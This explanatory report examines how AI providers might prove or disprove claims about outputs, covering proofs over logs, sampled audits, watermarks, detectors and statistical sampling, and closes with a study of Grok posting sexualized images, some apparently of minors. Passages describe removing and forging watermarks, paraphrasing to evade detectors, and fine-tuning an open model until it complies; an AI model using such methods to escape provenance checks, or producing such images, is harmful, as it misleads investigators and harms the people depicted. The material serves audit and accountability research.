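The models in the table differ greatly in size, so the times aren't a ranking.

### Testing every entry in a log

Cryptographic proofs can also support a claim about a whole period, if the provider has committed to a log. The provider runs a test P on every entry in the log. P might be a search for the words in the screenshot, or a classifier that recognizes instructions for nerve agents. The provider then proves that it used the entries under the published root, that it ran P correctly on each one, and that every result was negative. Without reading any of the conversations, an auditor learns that the log passed.

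ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to training data. A developer commits to its dataset and its weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Someone can then request any agreed calculation on the hidden data, as a photographer might to find out whether it contains a particular picture. The developer publishes the answer with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. The researchers demonstrated this with image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are much smaller than a chatbot. For a log of outputs, the calculation would be P. Developers can prove a model's scores on test questions in much the same way, which is relevant to claims about its capabilities.

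For the log in the earlier example, with eight answers and root 95, the provider would prove eight negative results. The commitment must include the number of entries, or the provider could run P on seven and leave out the one that fails. Real systems would probably divide the log into blocks, prove each block separately and then prove that all the block proofs are valid.

The proof establishes what P returned, and P makes mistakes. If P catches 95 percent of nerve-agent instructions and the log contains one set, there is a 5 percent chance that P will miss it and the provider will have a valid proof that P found nothing. P will also flag harmless answers. If it is no more precise than the classifier imagined earlier for an enclave, it will flag thousands of them in March, so even an honest provider will be unable to prove that P found nothing. The provider could instead prove that every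 entry either passes P or appears on a list of flagged entries, and let an auditor read the flagged ones. It could also make P less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then P would miss more nerve-agent instructions.

The parties have to agree on P, as they do on the meaning of "produced", before the provider examines the log. Whatever P is, the proof can cover only answers that entered the log.

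A universal proof over a log doesn't require any proof of inference, because P depends only on the text of each entry, not on how that text was produced. Proofs of inference would help against false entries. If the provider replaced a dangerous answer with an invented refusal, it would have to prove that the logged request and seed led to the refusal, and with an exact system like Sable it couldn't. The provider could get around this by also replacing the request with one that the model really would refuse. To prevent that, the user's device would need a receipt for the original request.

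### The cost of proving every answer

The hypothetical provider generates 500 billion tokens a day, or about 5.8 million a second. At 110 tokens a second per H100, proving them all would keep about 53,000 H100s running continuously, more than half of the provider's assumed 100,000 accelerators. This is a lower bound because it assumes that FlashProve's optional setting is no slower than the default and that the provider generates nothing beyond the visible answers. It also leaves out prompt tokens, which count toward the 110 tokens a second. If the average prompt were as long as the average answer, the provider would need about 105,000 H100s.

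With the default setting, each generated token needs its own proof. One H100 proves 24 tokens every 223 seconds, so the provider would need about 54 million H100s, more than twice the number of advanced AI chips in the world.

A billion proofs a day would also take up nearly 19 petabytes, and checking them at 21 seconds each would keep about 243,000 CPU threads busy around the clock. Solberg says a FlashProve commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The provider would therefore need about 60 commitments a day, and an auditor would want evidence that they are all to the same weights.

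Proving a classifier's results over the log would take much less computation. In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve takes about 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token. If that held for a classifier with a billion parameters, one H100 could cover about 1,800 tokens a second, and the provider would need roughly 3,200 H100s to cover all its output. That is still a lot of hardware, but a large company could afford it. Attestation remains a cheaper way to show that a classifier or a model ran as described, for anyone who accepts the risks of trusting the hardware.

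### Proving a sample

A provider can do far less computation by proving only some of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor pose as an ordinary user, send random requests and demand proofs of the answers afterward. The server can't tell which requests come from the auditor, so it has to process all of them honestly.

The server commits in advance to a full-precision version of the model. As it answers each request, it also commits to the scores it used to choose each token. For an audited request, it proves how far those scores were from the ones the full-precision model would have given. Rounding produces small, predictable differences, while a cheaper model produces larger ones. This method doesn't need a whole-number model, and the prototype reduced the server's throughput by only about 1 percent.

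In the paper's example, a provider cheats on a share α = 0.1 of requests, and the test recognizes only 1 percent of the dishonest answers but never accuses an honest one. Each audited request then has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the provider. To get the chance of escape down to 5 percent, the auditor needs

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

requests. This number doesn't grow with the service, so 3,000 would be enough even for a provider with billions of users.

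The method is suited to catching companies that overcharge or quietly substitute cheaper models. Such a company gains nothing from cheating once, and Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest server misbehaves on at least 10 percent of queries. But a provider that denies producing one particular answer may have served the right model every time, and that model may have written the nerve-agent instructions. All 3,000 proofs would then be valid. The auditor's requests also can't include the one in the screenshot, because somebody else sent it. Sampling from the March log wouldn't help much either, because a random sample would almost certainly miss a single answer, just as an inspector's random checks at a data center would.

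Anchuri and colleagues check a sample of the steps within a single calculation. Their server commits to all the model's internal values, and the verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each point on the path, the verifier computes the weighted sum of the values that feed into it, applies the published rule, and checks that the result matches the committed value. They follow a whole path because differences between models tend to appear in the later layers, so a check on one random value would often land where both models agree. The method takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. In their tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, it detected every model that behaved very differently. However, it reveals some of the model's internal values, and its guarantee covers only substantially different models, not small changes to one answer.

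In a dispute over one screenshot, the provider can prove every answer the account received on the day in question, rather than a random sample, if the account holder cooperates. Suppose there were 40 answers, each at most 4,096 tokens including its prompt, from a model like the one Solberg tested. Sable could prove them in about an hour for less than three dollars, and 40 proofs are far too few to leak the weights to an auditor. The proofs would show that none of those 40 requests produced the instructions. They would not show whether the account made other requests that day, which would have to be checked against the account holder's own records.

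## Open weights, watermarks and detectors

Logs, enclaves and proofs of inference depend on somebody controlling the machines that run the model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control over every copy other people download.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a gateway or log. They choose the prompt, seed and temperature, and can leave out the safety filter. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. The developer can't undo the release, because taking down the download page leaves every existing copy in place.

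Under Zhao's rule, the claim that no copy of an open model produced the disputed text can never be "supported", because a copy on a stranger's laptop could produce it without changing any record that an auditor can read. The claim is also easy to make false. If the hypothetical provider had published its weights, somebody who wanted to embarrass it could paste the nerve-agent instructions into a downloaded copy and ask the model to repeat them. If the model refused, they could fine-tune it until it complied. A copy of the model, or at least an altered copy, would then have produced the text, even if the original screenshot was a forgery.

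The developer can still make narrower claims.

| Claim | Effect of publishing the weights | What the developer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The text may have come from a copy elsewhere | The text did not come from the developer's own service |
| Period | Other people's copies produce outputs that nobody counts | The developer's own service produced nothing of that kind |
| Capability | Anyone can test the model, and anyone can change it | The unmodified model gave certain results under stated settings |
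| All-copies | Nobody can list all the copies | Nothing |

The developer can make the capability claim precise by publishing a hash of the released file. Anyone can then check whether their copy is the one the developer tested. A different hash shows that the file has changed, but not that the change matters. For example, people often compress weights to fit on smaller machines, which changes the hash even if the model gives nearly the same answers.

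When a model's weights are open, whoever ran the copy that might have produced an output becomes responsible for supporting any claim about it. A company that hosts an open model has its own gateway and can keep logs, use enclaves or prove its answers. Unlike with a closed model, customers and auditors already have the weights, so they can re-run the company's requests. A company that fine-tunes the model needs to test the result itself, because the developer tested a different model. If somebody runs the model on a laptop, the only records are on that laptop, and its owner can delete them.

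When no useful records exist, an investigator has only the output to examine. It may contain a watermark or statistical traces of the model that produced it.

### How a text watermark works

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to mark text as the model writes it. In the green-list method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token before choosing the next token. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, the second normally has a 24 percent chance of being chosen. If it is the only green token and the bonus is 1, its chance rises to 47 percent. The lists change after every token, so a reader doesn't notice a preference for particular words.

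The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in the text. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-token passage without a watermark will contain about 100 green tokens. It will contain 117 or more only about 1 percent of the time, so the provider could set the threshold at 117. If the bonus raises the green share to 60 percent, the detector will catch about 69 percent of watermarked passages of that length. For 400 tokens, a threshold of 224 gives about the same false alarm rate and catches about 95 percent.

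Google's SynthID for text adds a watermark without changing the model's scores. The software draws several candidate tokens according to their usual probabilities and uses the key to give each one a second, random-looking score. It then compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and keeps the one with the higher second score each time until one is left. The detector recalculates the second scores and checks whether the tokens in the text score unusually high.

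Both methods need the model to have several plausible words to choose from. If one token has a 99 percent probability, nearly all the candidates in the tournament will be that token, and the winner will carry almost no information about the key. Mathematical text is therefore harder to watermark than an essay.

Google was already marking text with SynthID in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026 in response to EU law. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic is marking text worldwide from every Claude model launched since August 2, and will add older models later. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works*, the mark indicates how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text, but nobody can trace it to a person or a chat. The provider therefore can't use a mark to find the matching entry in its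 log.

OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false alarm rate of 1 percent, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. The rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

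### How an image watermark works

SynthID's image version adds its mark after the picture is finished, so it works with any image generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google trained two neural networks together. The first makes faint changes to a picture. Other software then crops, compresses or recolors the picture, and the second network predicts whether it contains the mark. Training adjusts both networks until the second is usually right and people can't see the changes. The mark can also carry a short message, called a payload, which might identify the company whose model made the picture. The version Google offers to other companies can carry 136 bits.

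Other methods embed a pattern in the random noise that many image generators start from. The detector works backward from the finished picture to estimate that noise, then checks it for the pattern.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version of SynthID on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as rotation, compression and added text. They set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm. The detector found 99.98 percent of the marks when the strength of each edit was random, and 99.72 percent when every edit was at its harshest setting. The seven rival models they tested found between 54 and 83 percent at the harshest settings. These are Google's own results, and the tests didn't include deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

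### When the detector finds no mark

Suppose a provider runs its detector on a disputed output and finds nothing. How much this helps its case depends on two rates. Let d be the share of the provider's own outputs in which the detector would find a mark, after whatever edits are likely. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of other people's outputs in which it would wrongly find one. A negative result multiplies the odds that the output came from the provider by

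(1 − d)/(1 − f).

This number is called the likelihood ratio. If d is 0.9 and f is 0.01, it is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10. An investigator who started with even odds would now put the chance that the output was the provider's at about 9 percent. If d is 0.3 instead, the chance is about 41 percent.

| Case | d | f | Chance that the output is the provider's, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
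| SynthID image mark, harshest everyday edits | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI text mark, 400 tokens on psychology | 0.95 | 0.01 | 5% |
| OpenAI text mark, 200 tokens on psychology | 0.80 | 0.01 | 17% |
| OpenAI text mark, a quarter of the words changed | 0.17 | 0.01 | 46% |
| Any mark, after a successful attempt to remove it | about 0 | 0.01 | 50% |

The starting odds matter too. If other evidence had already reduced the chance to 10 percent, a negative result with d at 0.9 would reduce it to about 1 percent.

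The rates in a developer's tests overstate d if the service doesn't mark everything. OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and API customers have to turn marking on. Suppose 30 percent of a provider's outputs carry a mark and the detector finds 80 percent of those. Then d is about 0.25, and a negative result leaves a 43 percent chance that the output is the provider's. For an answer from before the service started marking, d equals f, so a negative result is no evidence of whether the provider's model wrote it.

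The terms of the claim also affect d. If the provider denies only that it produced the exact words in the screenshot, d is the rate for unedited text of that length, because an edited version would no longer be the text that the service sent. If the denial also covers reworded answers, the provider has to use the much lower rate for paraphrases.

Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026 and warns users that a negative result doesn't rule out AI generation. The detector recognizes only marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). OpenAI's tool for images and audio checks for both watermarks and signed metadata, a record of the file's origin that a screenshot removes. If it finds neither, it draws no firm conclusion, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for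 a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Gowal and colleagues recommend letting a detector abstain when its score falls between the usual ranges for watermarked and unwatermarked pictures. This limits both false positives and false negatives but leaves more cases without an answer. An abstention would fit Zhao's "undecidable" better than a forced yes or no.

Watermarks can do little to support a period claim. A regulator could scan public websites for marked pictures of an illegal kind, and finding one made during the period would be evidence against the provider's claim. Finding none would provide no evidence about pictures that users kept private.

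### Rewording and removal

Even casual editing can make a text watermark much harder to detect. In the green-list method, changing one word affects the test for that word and the next one, because each list depends on the preceding token. If somebody replaces a random quarter of the words, only about 56 percent of the tokens will be unchanged and still follow an unchanged token. In the earlier 200-token example, the detection rate would fall from 69 percent to about 23 percent. OpenAI's method may not work this way, but its reported fall to 17 percent is similar.

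SynthID's text mark also becomes much weaker when somebody rewords a passage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites WaterPark, a 2025 study that tested ten text watermarks against 12 kinds of attack. The detection rate for SynthID fell from 99.8 percent on clean text to 49.8 percent after moderate paraphrasing. After ChatGPT rewrote the text once, detection rates were below 30 percent for every method. Results also varied greatly between models. Under the same attack, the detector for the green-list method found 85.8 percent of marked texts from one model and 33.4 percent from another.

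Detectors did even worse in Tamim and Khan's own test, missing 70 to 83 percent of watermarked texts before anyone had edited them. But the test used only 30 texts per method, fairly small models and an open-source imitation of SynthID, so these figures are poor estimates of how commercial systems perform. They do show that a provider can't use one model's detection rate in a dispute about another.

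A watermark can be removed without ruining the text. Li and colleagues compared several attacks and counted a success only if the result was also well written. On their main dataset, a more specialized method removed the most marks, but asking a language model to rewrite the passage succeeded more often. The person who posts a screenshot therefore doesn't need special skills to remove a mark.

Image marks survive everyday edits far better, but not every deliberate attack. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) removed SynthID's mark from every picture they tried, without visible damage and without access to the detector. They also attacked nine other image watermarks, and the detectors then recovered the hidden bits with an average accuracy of 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 0.3 percent in the table therefore applies only to pictures that people have merely shared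 and recompressed, not to those whose origin somebody had a reason to hide.

### Whether any watermark can resist removal

Better watermarks might not solve this problem. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, someone with limited computing power can erase any watermark without making the output noticeably worse.

An attacker can probably remove a watermark from a model's answer if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version still answers the prompt well. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. An attacker who keeps making changes and rejects those that harm the answer will eventually reach a good answer that barely depends on the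 original. A detector with few false alarms can't report a mark in most good answers, because people and other models could have written them, so it will probably find none in this one.

The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, and the attacker doesn't need the key. Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing text watermarks and several image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models are better at judging and changing text.

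A watermark can be useful without being strong. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and resource-intensive. That might be enough for a provider that mostly faces careless users, but a dispute over a harmful output is a case where somebody might take the trouble to remove the mark.

The second assumption can also fail when a prompt has only a few good answers, such as a short proof or a list of exact quantities, because random changes will nearly always spoil the answer. But the model has little choice of words in those cases, so the watermark is weak to begin with.

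The theorem also matters much less when a provider denies having produced exact words than when it denies having supplied the instructions in any form. The attack replaces the original text with a different one, so the provider could truthfully deny having produced the new wording.

### Forged marks

A forged watermark can make somebody else's output look like the provider's. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes an attacker who generates harmful text with an open model, then adds a provider's watermark to implicate that provider.

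Existing text watermarks can be forged. In Li and colleagues' tests on green-list watermarks, detectors accepted 98 to 100 percent of one method's forgeries, though the success rate was 47 to 64 percent when the text also had to be well written. That method needed information about the model's token probabilities, which many services don't reveal. For some image watermarks, a forger needs only one marked picture and a substitute model, according to *Reject and Report* (2026). An existing defense still accepted up to 46 percent of one type of forgery.

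Forgery makes a positive result less convincing. Suppose a detector finds the mark in 80 percent of the provider's outputs and 1 percent of other outputs. Finding the mark then multiplies the odds that an output is the provider's by 80, so an investigator who started at even odds should be about 99 percent sure. If one hoaxer in ten can forge the mark, however, the detector will find it in about 11 percent of hoaxes. Finding the mark then multiplies the odds by only about 7, and the same investigator should be about 88 percent sure.

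A provider can defend against forged watermarks by keeping several secret keys and choosing one at random for each output. Under the 2025 proposal, the detector accepts a text only if it finds exactly one key's mark. A forger who has learned from many marked texts is likely to reproduce traces of several keys, so finding two or more marks is evidence of tampering. Adding keys also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four keys and a 1 percent false alarm rate for each, about 4 percent of unmarked texts would appear to carry at least one mark, so the provider would need stricter thresholds.

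Even when a forgery fails, it is useful for the provider to know that someone attempted it. *Reject and Report* points out that an ordinary detector doesn't reveal this, because a forged picture it rejects looks like any other unmarked one. Other researchers try to tie the mark to the picture's content. *MetaSeal* (2025) does this with cryptography, so that a mark copied onto an unrelated picture should no longer be valid.

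Gowal and colleagues suggest also requiring the disputed picture to match one of the provider's stored outputs. A picture with a forged mark would then fail the check unless the provider's service had made a similar one. This protects an honest provider, but a dishonest one could delete the stored copy and call a genuine mark a forgery. An outsider would again need evidence that the records were complete.

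A genuine watermark can also mislead. Google's detector reports that an AI model probably generated *or edited* the file, so a real photograph could carry the mark because someone used an AI tool to brighten it. Tamim and Khan add that a model trained on another model's outputs can inherit traces of its watermark, so marked text might come from a competitor's model that has never run on the provider's machines.

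### Marks inside open weights

The usual text watermarks don't work for open models, because the person running the model controls how the software picks each token and can switch the watermark off. Researchers have instead tried to build the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces certain words more often whatever software runs it.

These marks have to survive the changes people normally make to open models. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists four common ones: compressing the weights to lower precision, removing some of them, merging models and fine-tuning. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests four such watermarks on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. All four became harder to detect as the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 60 million tokens of web text, though OpenStamp's own mark lasted best. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can also leave the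 mark strong in general text but weak in replies to instructions, which are the outputs most likely to cause a dispute.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, and it does surprising damage. In the simplest version, the software averages each weight. If the developer added a small change Δ to a weight W to create the mark, averaging it with the unmarked original gives

½(W + Δ) + ½W = W + Δ/2,

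so half of the change disappears. Repeating the merge leaves a quarter. People don't have to intend any harm to do this, since merged models often perform well. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) counts more than 40,000 of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and proposes a mark designed to last longer.

A surviving watermark would be evidence that the text came from some descendant of the released model. It wouldn't identify who ran the model, or rule out the developer's own service if that service used the same weights. A missing watermark would be very weak evidence that no copy of the model produced the text, because anyone could have removed it.

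### Likelihood tests

An investigator can also look for traces that nobody deliberately put in a text. A likelihood test runs the disputed text through a model and computes the probability the model assigns to each token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text.

A low likelihood doesn't rule out that the model wrote a text. If a model gives every token in a 500-token answer a probability of 0.5, the likelihood of the whole answer is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Yet that answer could be typical of the model, because the model could have written an enormous number of others. The likelihood also depends on the prompt, which the investigator may not know. A strange text becomes very likely if the prompt was "repeat the following", followed by the text itself.

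One exception involves services that pick each token only from, say, the 50 most probable. If the investigator knows the complete prompt, the model version and this rule, and the disputed text contains a token ranked far below 50th, the service couldn't have produced the text from that prompt.

A high likelihood under a model does not prove that the model wrote the text. Familiar phrases are likely under almost every model, and models can repeat parts of books that people wrote. Comparing two models helps only if one of them must be the author. Suppose model A gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.50 and model B gives each a probability of 0.48. The text is then about 700 million times as likely under A, which is overwhelming evidence for A over B, but the real author could still be a person or a third model fine-tuned from A.

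Detectors of AI-written text use similar calculations to answer the broader question of whether AI wrote a text. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a text's tokens are more probable than the alternatives a model would typically choose in their place. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested it on 100 human and 100 machine texts. A randomly chosen machine text scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 95 percent of the time, but this fell to 81 percent when software paraphrased every text before scoring. The researchers concluded that a paraphrase mostly reflects the program that wrote it and overwrites traces of the original author.

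Paraphrasing had less effect in other tests. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that paraphrasing machine texts reduced Fast-DetectGPT's scores by less than three points on each of three datasets. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the older DetectGPT became almost useless. The studies used different paraphrasing programs and measures, so an investigator shouldn't expect one error rate to apply everywhere. Even a detector that worked on every paraphrase would establish only that some machine probably wrote the text, while the provider in the nerve-agent dispute needs to know whether its own model did.

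### Model fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes one model from others. Some developers could create one deliberately by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If a website gives that answer, it is probably running a copy of the model or one derived from it. This could help the developer of an open model show that somebody else was hosting it. But the test only identifies the model a website is running during the test, and can't show which model wrote an existing text.

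To identify which model wrote an existing text, an investigator could train a classifier on many answers from several models to recognize each one's habits of wording and formatting. The classifier might pick the right one of five models 97 percent of the time, but it would still name one of the five if a person or a sixth model had written the nerve-agent instructions. It could also wrongly name the provider's chatbot if someone had asked another model to imitate it, or if a competitor had trained its model on the chatbot's answers. The 97 percent would apply only if the investigator already knew that one of the five models had written the text and that nobody had tried to disguise it.

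## Sampling: showing that an output is rare

Watermarks and fingerprints help only when there is a particular output to examine. A regulator who wants to know whether the hypothetical provider delivered any nerve-agent instructions in March may not have one. Nobody can read all 31 billion outputs, but an auditor can examine a random sample. The sample can put an upper limit on how common such instructions were, though it can't show that there were none.

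### What a clean sample establishes

Let p be the share of outputs that contain such instructions. A randomly chosen output is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the auditor finds nothing in n outputs, the question is how large p could be before that result became implausible. Auditors often draw the line at a probability of 5 percent, which gives

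(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the auditor examines 20 million outputs and finds no instructions. That is the number of ChatGPT logs a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over in a copyright case. The upper limit is then 3/20,000,000, or 1.5 in 10 million. At 1 billion outputs a day, that rate would still mean 150 sets of instructions a day, or 4,650 in March.

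The auditor would report this limit with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of random samples of this size would contain no instance of the output. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the limit rises to 230 a day.

A single hit would refute the period claim but would only raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 237 a day. A provider that had claimed to deliver fewer than 300 a day could still be right.

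No practical sample can support a claim of zero. If the March log contains exactly one set of instructions, a sample of 20 million outputs has about a 1 in 1,550 chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to examine 95 percent of the log, or about 29.5 billion outputs.

### When the detector makes mistakes

Reading 20 million outputs at a minute each would take one person about 160 working years, so software has to do most of the work. If the software catches only a share s of the dangerous answers, the limit becomes

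p ≈ 3/(n × s).

A detector that catches 95 percent raises the limit only slightly, from 150 to 158 a day. One that catches half raises it to 300, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 1,500.

The auditor has to estimate s by testing the detector on known examples, and the same formula applies to that test. If the detector catches all 100 examples, it could still miss up to 3 percent of similar ones. It could miss far more of the real outputs if they are in code or in a language the test didn't cover.

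The auditor also shouldn't use the provider's safety filter as the classifier. The filter will already have blocked nearly everything it recognizes, so s would be close to zero for the answers that reached users. The sample would then look clean however many dangerous answers had got through.

A person has to check the answers that the detector flags, because some will be false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag about 2,000 in the sample. Counting all of these as dangerous would give an estimate of 100,000 sets of instructions a day. A chemist who spent five minutes on each could check them in about a month of full-time work. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, about two of the flagged answers would actually be dangerous. The limit also has to account for dangerous answers that the detector or the chemist misses. If the detector catches 95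 percent of them and the chemist recognizes 90 percent of those, together they catch 85.5 percent. If the chemist then finds no dangerous answers in the sample, the upper limit is 175 a day.

### Who draws the sample

The formula assumes that every output has the same chance of selection. A provider that draws its own sample can break this assumption without falsifying any entries. Suppose the service delivers 150 sets of instructions a day, so that 5 percent of samples are clean. If the provider secretly draws 20 samples, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is clean, and it can give the regulator only that one.

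The provider should publish a signed tree head, which commits it to the log's contents, before anyone draws the sample. If it knew which entries would be sampled before it made this commitment, it could replace any dangerous ones among them. Someone other than the provider then picks entry numbers at random, and the provider hands over those entries with inclusion proofs.

The auditor also has to decide in advance how to treat entries the provider can't produce. If 200 of the 20 million are missing, all 200 might have contained instructions. That would be 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 a day, far more than the 150 the formula allows. Outputs that were never logged can't be selected, so the limit doesn't cover them.

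The auditor should sample the same unit that the claim counts, such as answers or accounts. If the auditor picks 1 million accounts and reads 20 answers from each, the answers aren't 20 million independent draws, because a user who gets one dangerous answer will often ask for more. In the worst case, when all the dangerous answers go to a few accounts, the sample is only as informative as 1 million draws.

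### Sampling risky outputs more heavily

Most of the 31 billion outputs have nothing to do with chemistry, so a simple random sample consists mostly of outputs on unrelated topics, such as recipes and homework. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the log into groups, called strata, and samples some more heavily than others.

Suppose software puts the 0.1 percent of outputs that discuss toxic chemicals, 31 million in March, in one stratum. The service delivered 310 sets of nerve-agent instructions that month, 279 of them in this stratum. With a perfect detector, a simple random sample of 20 million of the month's outputs has only an 18 percent chance of finding any of the 310 sets. If the auditor instead randomly samples 10 million outputs from the chemical stratum and 10 million from everything else, the sample should contain about 90 sets.

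A clean result is harder to interpret. Only 10 million of the sampled outputs come from outside the chemical stratum, so the limit for that part of the log is about 300 a day, twice the limit that a simple sample gives for the whole log. The auditor can set a much lower limit with good evidence that the sorting software recognizes most of the relevant answers. If the software puts at least 90 percent of nerve-agent instructions in the chemical stratum, a clean sample limits the total for all of March to about nine. That evidence has to come from tests on known examples, which have the same weaknesses as the tests of the detector.

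### Musk's denial about Grok

In January 2026, outsiders used samples to study the images at issue in a denial about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

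On January 14, Musk wrote on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026) reports that he also said in the post that Grok generates images only when users ask, that it "will refuse to produce anything illegal", and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes have unexpected results, which the company would fix immediately.

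The opening statement is about Musk's own knowledge and covers only images that show both nudity and minors. "Literally zero" could mean that Musk knew of none or that there were none. The statement about refusing illegal requests is a capability claim, with an exception for hacking. Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026) described the denial more broadly, as covering "explicit" images of minors rather than only naked ones.

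### What the outside studies counted

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published its estimate on January 22. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X in the 11 days starting December 29. Conger and colleagues report that CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

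The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports CCDH's figures. CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, of which 101 seemed to show children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,338 that seem to show children.

The estimate for children has a wide margin because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This presents the middle of the range as a minimum. It also applies a legal term to CCDH's category, which includes children in swimwear and doesn't match the legal definition.

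Mistakes about age could affect the estimate more than chance in the sampling. CCDH's table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, but South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson who called the sample "manually reviewed". If 1 in 250 of the sexualized adults were misclassified as children, about half of the 101 counted as children would be errors. Mistaking children for adults would make the estimate too low.

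*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European research group AI Forensics, covers another 20,000 images that Grok posted from December 25 to January 1. Bouchaud collected them without filtering for content but did not claim that the collection was complete or that the results applied beyond it. Google's Gemini model classed 53 percent of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 2 percent as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked that 2 percent by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young.

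CCDH's share of sexualized children was more than three times as high as Bouchaud's. The periods overlapped by only four days, and the definitions differed. The manual check also covered only pictures that Gemini had put in the younger group, so it would have missed any child Gemini had classified as an adult.

In a separate estimate for The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. CCDH's 65 percent also included men and children. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over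 a single day.

These studies are strong evidence that Grok posted sexualized images on a huge scale, but none of them counted naked minors. Even if CCDH had checked for nudity and found no naked children in its sample, the upper limit from the 3/n formula would have been about 690 among the 4.6 million images. That result would not have supported the claim of "literally zero", although a sample of that size could have refuted it.

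### Evidence closer to the denial

Other evidence bears more directly on what Musk denied, though it isn't from random samples. A week before Musk's post, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that works against child sexual abuse online, said it had found criminal images on a dark web forum. NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the images included topless pictures of girls and that forum users said Grok had made them. xAI could have searched its records for matching pictures. A match would have confirmed the users' account, but failing to find one would not have shown whether the account was true.

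AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some showed people the researchers suspected were minors. The researchers reported these images to French regulators and to a French organization that identifies child abuse material. The brief gives no separate figure for naked minors.

| Evidence | Minors | Nudity | Made by Grok |
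|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH's sample | 101 likely children | Not required by the definition | Yes |
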